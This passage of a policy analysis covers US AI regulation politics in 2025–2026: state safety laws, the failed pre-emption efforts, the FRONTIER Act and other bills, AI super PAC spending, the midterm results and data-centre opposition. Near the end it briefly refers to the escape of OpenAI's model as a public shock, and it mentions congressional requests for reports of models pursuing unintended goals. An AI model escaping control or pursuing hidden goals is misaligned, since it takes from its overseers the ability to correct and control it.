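A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains that the law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report safety incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores wrote. Illinois went further and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Because of this, Rebecca Kern, a technology journalist,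 expects a federal law on the same model to meet less resistance from the industry.

Democrats govern all three states, so the laws show that Democrats can agree on modest safety rules once large companies accept them. The laws provide little evidence about whether Republicans would vote for the same rules.

### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress first tried to use the budget to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill passed by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic support. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it and said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there.

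On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). All 47 senators who sit with the Democrats voted to remove it, as did all 53 Republicans except Thom Tillis of North Carolina.

Senators agreed less than the count suggests. Ted Cruz, the clause's chief sponsor, also voted to remove it. He had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, but she withdrew her support and he no longer had the votes. Some of the 99 would presumably have accepted pre-emption in another form. Because Democrats were united against the clause, a few Republicans were enough to defeat it, and once it was certain to fail, senators had nothing to gain by defending it.

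Supporters of pre-emption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, but that failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### Trump's order and Republican resistance in the states

Trump signed his own order on 11 December 2025. It created the Justice Department task force to sue states and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Democrats and some of Trump's MAGA supporters in the Republican Party objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

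An executive order can't repeal a state's law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued this point against each of the administration's moves. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists these moves, none of which is a statute: the order, a proposed framework for legislation in March 2026, and a draft statement in July in which the Federal Trade Commission claimed that federal rules could override parts of state AI laws.

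Colorado changed its law anyway. In 2024 it had passed broad rules against discrimination by AI, which Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged in court. Legislators rewrote the law before any judge ruled, and the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the new version in May 2026. Butler's group complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

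Republicans in two conservative states instead backed state AI regulation. In Florida, Ron DeSantis kept defending it after the order. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, the candidate who will succeed DeSantis, and Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

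In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like California's law, with published safety plans, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and intends to bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He wants states to keep control of matters such as children's online safety, faked videos and fraud.

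Fiefia's position shows why opposition to federal pre-emption is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. A Republican can object to the federal government overruling Utah on chatbots for children without having any view on extinction. One who does fear extinction might still prefer a single national rule, because a company could otherwise move its work to the state with the weakest law.

### Four bills in Congress

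Members of Congress have proposed rules that range from outside audits to a complete ban. The Hawley-Blumenthal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would make companies submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine companies that refused at least $1 million a day. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, Reason reported in November 2026.

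| Bill | Sponsors | Main provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Federal tests before release | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), with Lori Trahan (Democrat) and others from both parties | Published safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | Not passed; Trahan is rewriting it |
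| AI Kill Switch Act | Support from both parties | A means of shutting AI systems down | Not passed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent who sits with the Democrats) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | Not passed |

The most ambitious bill comes from the left, as one would expect if stricter bills lose Republican support. But Hawley's bill is also strict, since it would let the government keep a product off the market. A senator can sponsor a bill like this without persuading his party to vote for it.

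Obernolte and Trahan tried to write a bill that could pass, and its history is the best available test of whether the parties can agree on the details. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful action without human oversight. The largest developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have been fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

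In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Republicans and the industry would have gained the uniform national rules they had failed to get from the Senate in 2025, and Democrats would have gained audits.

Almost all unions and consumer advocates rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times, and a commission of House Democrats rejected it too. Brad Carson of Public First said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that tying the states' hands would be "a generational mistake". The draft he opposed contained stricter federal rules on catastrophic risk than any then in force. He evidently trusted the states more than Congress to provide safeguards, which is reasonable given Congress's record.

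The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bills on research and technology passed the House Science Committee in July. The rules on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the act, said in September that he had not yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor".

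As a sponsor, Obernolte might make safety rules acceptable to other Republicans. He has a master's degree related to AI and founded a video-game company. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) adds that Trump has endorsed him several times and that he voted against certifying Biden's election victory. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him presenting the bill as a way to protect Americans from catastrophe, give companies clear rules and keep the United States ahead. That gave his party a reason to support safety rules without being hostile to business.

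The bargain came under strain as soon as Democrats won Congress. Two weeks later, on 19 November, Trahan announced revisions that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. She also wants a new Office of AI Security, and power for officials to order companies to correct inadequate safeguards. These changes answer most objections from unions and safety advocates, but they remove most of what Republicans and the industry were getting in return. The two sides had made the deal when each expected to need the other, and Democrats now thought they could concede less, though neither side had abandoned the idea of federal safety rules.

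Democrats also disagree among themselves. Pramila Jayapal, a progressive from Washington state, wants AI companies to operate under federal charters that they would have to renew every ten years. A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Other Democrats would be content with national standards and audits.

### Super PAC spending and its results

The two largest AI funding networks each supported candidates from both parties. One of the first advertisements from Leading the Future, one of the two networks, praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology investment and China but not AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The network followed the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent heavily in 2024 to reward allies in both parties and frighten opponents.

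| Group | Aim | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light, uniform national rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 congressional candidates elected, with two races then undecided |
| Public First network | Stronger safeguards | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 congressional candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | Defeating the industry's allies | Over $1 million in its campaigns against Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint | Both lost |
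| Tomorrow Together | Electing Democrats who support regulation | $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators | Won all six of its races |

The first two rows come from NDTV Profit's account in the week of the election. Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but this doesn't mean that Leading the Future spent its money better. Many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without help. They had no particular record on AI, and the network was paying for their goodwill.

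Both networks had also mostly withdrawn before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept of federal records up to late October, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Primaries attract fewer voters, so a given sum can have more effect there.

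The most expensive of these fights was Alex Bores's June primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Because more AI money was spent for him than against him, and local primaries depend on much besides AI, his defeat does not prove the industry's power, although many people thought it did. The contest was between Democrats, so it is also not evidence about conflict between the parties.

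The victory hurt the industry. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October.

Leading the Future's riskier choices in November went badly. It and a closely linked group, Building the Future, spent a combined $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham lost although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after the network spent more than $500,000 on them.

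Public First's record was almost the reverse. The new House members it helped include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, but several of the Republicans it backed lost. A candidate's party predicted success better than their position on AI did.

Money doesn't reliably buy a politician's position either. Donalds turned against his backers on state laws, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the Democrats who benefited most from Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails". But the network doesn't need all its candidates to agree with it. A bill has to pass both chambers and escape a veto, and its opponents need to win at only one of those stages.

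The donors were more partisan than their super PACs. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns. The donors and employees who want more caution had given mostly to Democrats. Politicians who look at where the money comes from therefore have some reason to see AI regulation as a partisan issue, even though both networks court both parties.

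### Why the midterms don't isolate the effect of AI

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. A recount in Minnesota a month later brought them to 260 of the 435 House seats, their highest total since 1993, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Republicans have 173 and are favoured in the two undecided Louisiana seats, which go to run-offs on 12 December. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats and Republicans 44. The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) reports that Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans, their largest such gain in one election since 1958.

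Carson called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Some people in the industry replied that voters were judging Trump. Voters were angry about prices, corruption and the war with Iran, and they would probably have punished the president's party even if AI had never come up.

The groups that attacked the industry's allies can't easily take credit for the results. Tomorrow Together campaigned against the Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, and Guardrails Alliance campaigned against Flint. All three lost, but so did Republicans across the country whom neither group had mentioned. A group that targets mostly Republicans in a year when Republicans do badly will have a good record even if its advertisements change nobody's mind.

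A better test would compare candidates of the same party who differed over AI. Jimmy Gomez's defeat in California comes closest, because he lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, so the swing towards Democrats can't explain it. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 helping her and attacking him. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* lists Gomez among the Democrats that Leading the Future's Democratic arm endorsed but did not fund. Still, this was one race in a very liberal district, and Gonzalez-Torres ran to his left on other issues too.

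Texas offers evidence in the other direction. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition to data centres grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new ones, and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed sides. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that both men lost. Voters may not have believed them, or their position on data centres may have made little difference. Both men had still moved towards their voters and away from the president, which fits the view that politicians follow public opinion on AI at least as much as they lead it.

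In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But voters could call any number of issues major, and more of them named corruption, the cost of living, the war and immigration enforcement than AI. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes most AI regulation, points to polls in which people had to choose one issue. In an October survey by The New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1% chose AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote.

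Cato also reports that the issue was crucial or major to 55% of voters in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. These shares are similar even though Texas and Ohio were at the centre of the data-centre boom and candidates there argued about it constantly. This suggests that many people were expressing a general dislike of AI, or of the party they associated with it, more than reacting to the local campaign.

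People who called the issue important were more likely to vote for Democrats in all three states, but this doesn't show that AI was the reason for their vote. Someone who had already decided to vote against the Republicans could easily agree, when asked outside a polling station, that AI was one more reason to do so.

### Opposition to data centres and fear of extinction

NBC asked about AI and data centres together, but they raise different political questions. A data centre can increase electricity bills, use a town's water and keep people awake, whereas extinction is an abstract danger that a town council can't vote on.

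Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), exit polls found that most voters who identified as Republicans did not want a data centre in their area, though the Republicans who opposed one still voted mainly for their own party. Across all parties, most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. CBS gave no percentages by party, but an August survey of 1,000 adults did, and its researchers describe it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

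| Group | Opposed to a data centre in their community |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 76% |
| Independents | 67% |
| Republicans | 52% |

The party gap of 24 points is wide, though a majority of each party was on the same side. Among opponents, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. That comparison means little by itself, since Democrats were more likely to be opponents. But the researchers found that opponents were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They concluded that the issue may have lost Republicans votes. It is equally possible that people turned against Trump first, and then against the data centres he was promoting.

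Ballot measures are better evidence of agreement across parties because they carry no party label. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, ranging from bans to advisory votes. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. In a later count by the Center for AI Safety, voters sided against the industry in 44 of 45 measures.

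These were not a random sample of American towns. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes in the first count, and opponents of data centres had good reason to seek votes where they expected to win. But they won in both conservative and liberal places, and few other disputed questions get such one-sided results.

The reasons people gave had little to do with catastrophe. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, and the researchers' quoted example is a wish for AI to be "proven safe" before anyone builds on a massive scale, which could refer equally to extinction or to bad medical advice.

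Stopping a data centre would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety points out that a company can build in another state or country, and that better algorithms can make AI more capable without more computing power. Stopping one could therefore give an Ohio voter the quieter street he wanted without making a voter who feared losing control of AI any safer.

Some candidates did talk about extinction. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia who won re-election easily, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own products could end humanity. The speech combined fear of extinction with anger at the rich, and Republicans would find that version of the message hard to adopt. Nobody has measured how many votes the message won him.

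### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will take control of the committees on 3 January 2027. Leaders of House committees have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress within 48 hours of detecting a safety incident or finding a model pursuing goals it shouldn't, according to the National Law Review (2026). Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reports. Ed Markey, a senator from Massachusetts, has promised a large number of subpoenas.

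Hearings are the easiest part, because the president can't veto them. Democrats haven't yet settled who will hold them. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democrats' nominee for Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen favoured a joint committee with the House, but he lost the contest for party leader on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't given a view.

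Laws need far more agreement. The table assumes that every Democrat votes in favour and that everyone votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |

Four Republican senators are not many. Hawley has written a safety bill himself, and *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also names John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republican senators pressing for action. 80,000 Hours, which now concentrates on AI, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 votes.

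Overriding a veto would be much harder, because it would take a quarter of Republican senators and, if the party wins both Louisiana seats, about one in six of its House members. They would have to defy a president who can still influence their primaries. Before the election Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he has since suggested that he might cooperate on healthcare. He has also said he doesn't mind some guardrails for AI, so he might not veto a modest bill.

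Leading the Future now bases its argument on the number of votes a bill needs. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that anyone serious about regulation should build a broad coalition, since nothing can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Advocates of working with both parties would agree, but Hunt represents donors who want light rules, and a bill that needs more supporters will usually be weaker.

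Measures that burden few American voters have the best chance of passing. The National Law Review points to online protection for children and export controls on advanced chips. Members of both parties have criticised how the administration polices chip sales to China, and some are trying to add stricter controls to this year's defence bill. 80,000 Hours would add to the list rules requiring companies to protect their models from Chinese theft. It is less sure of whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches, but sees signs that they could attract very large majorities. Congress could attach some of these measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as government funding bills. It did this in 2022 with its law on preparing for global catastrophes.

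Such measures would make a disaster somewhat less likely, but none would slow the development of more powerful systems. 80,000 Hours thinks a slowdown is necessary and that Congress won't impose one until another incident shocks the public as much as the escape of OpenAI's model did. It advises supporters to have laws drafted before then. That plan depends on politicians from both parties reacting to the shock together, which they stopped doing after the first weeks of COVID-19, though an AI accident might give them a more obvious culprit than a virus did.

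Congress is now much less likely to pre-empt state AI laws, so states can keep passing them. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and they took full control of six more state governments. Most new AI laws will therefore probably come from Democratic states, whatever Republican voters think of them. Fiefia's bill in Utah will test whether a Republican legislature will pass its own safety rules while a Republican president is telling states not to.
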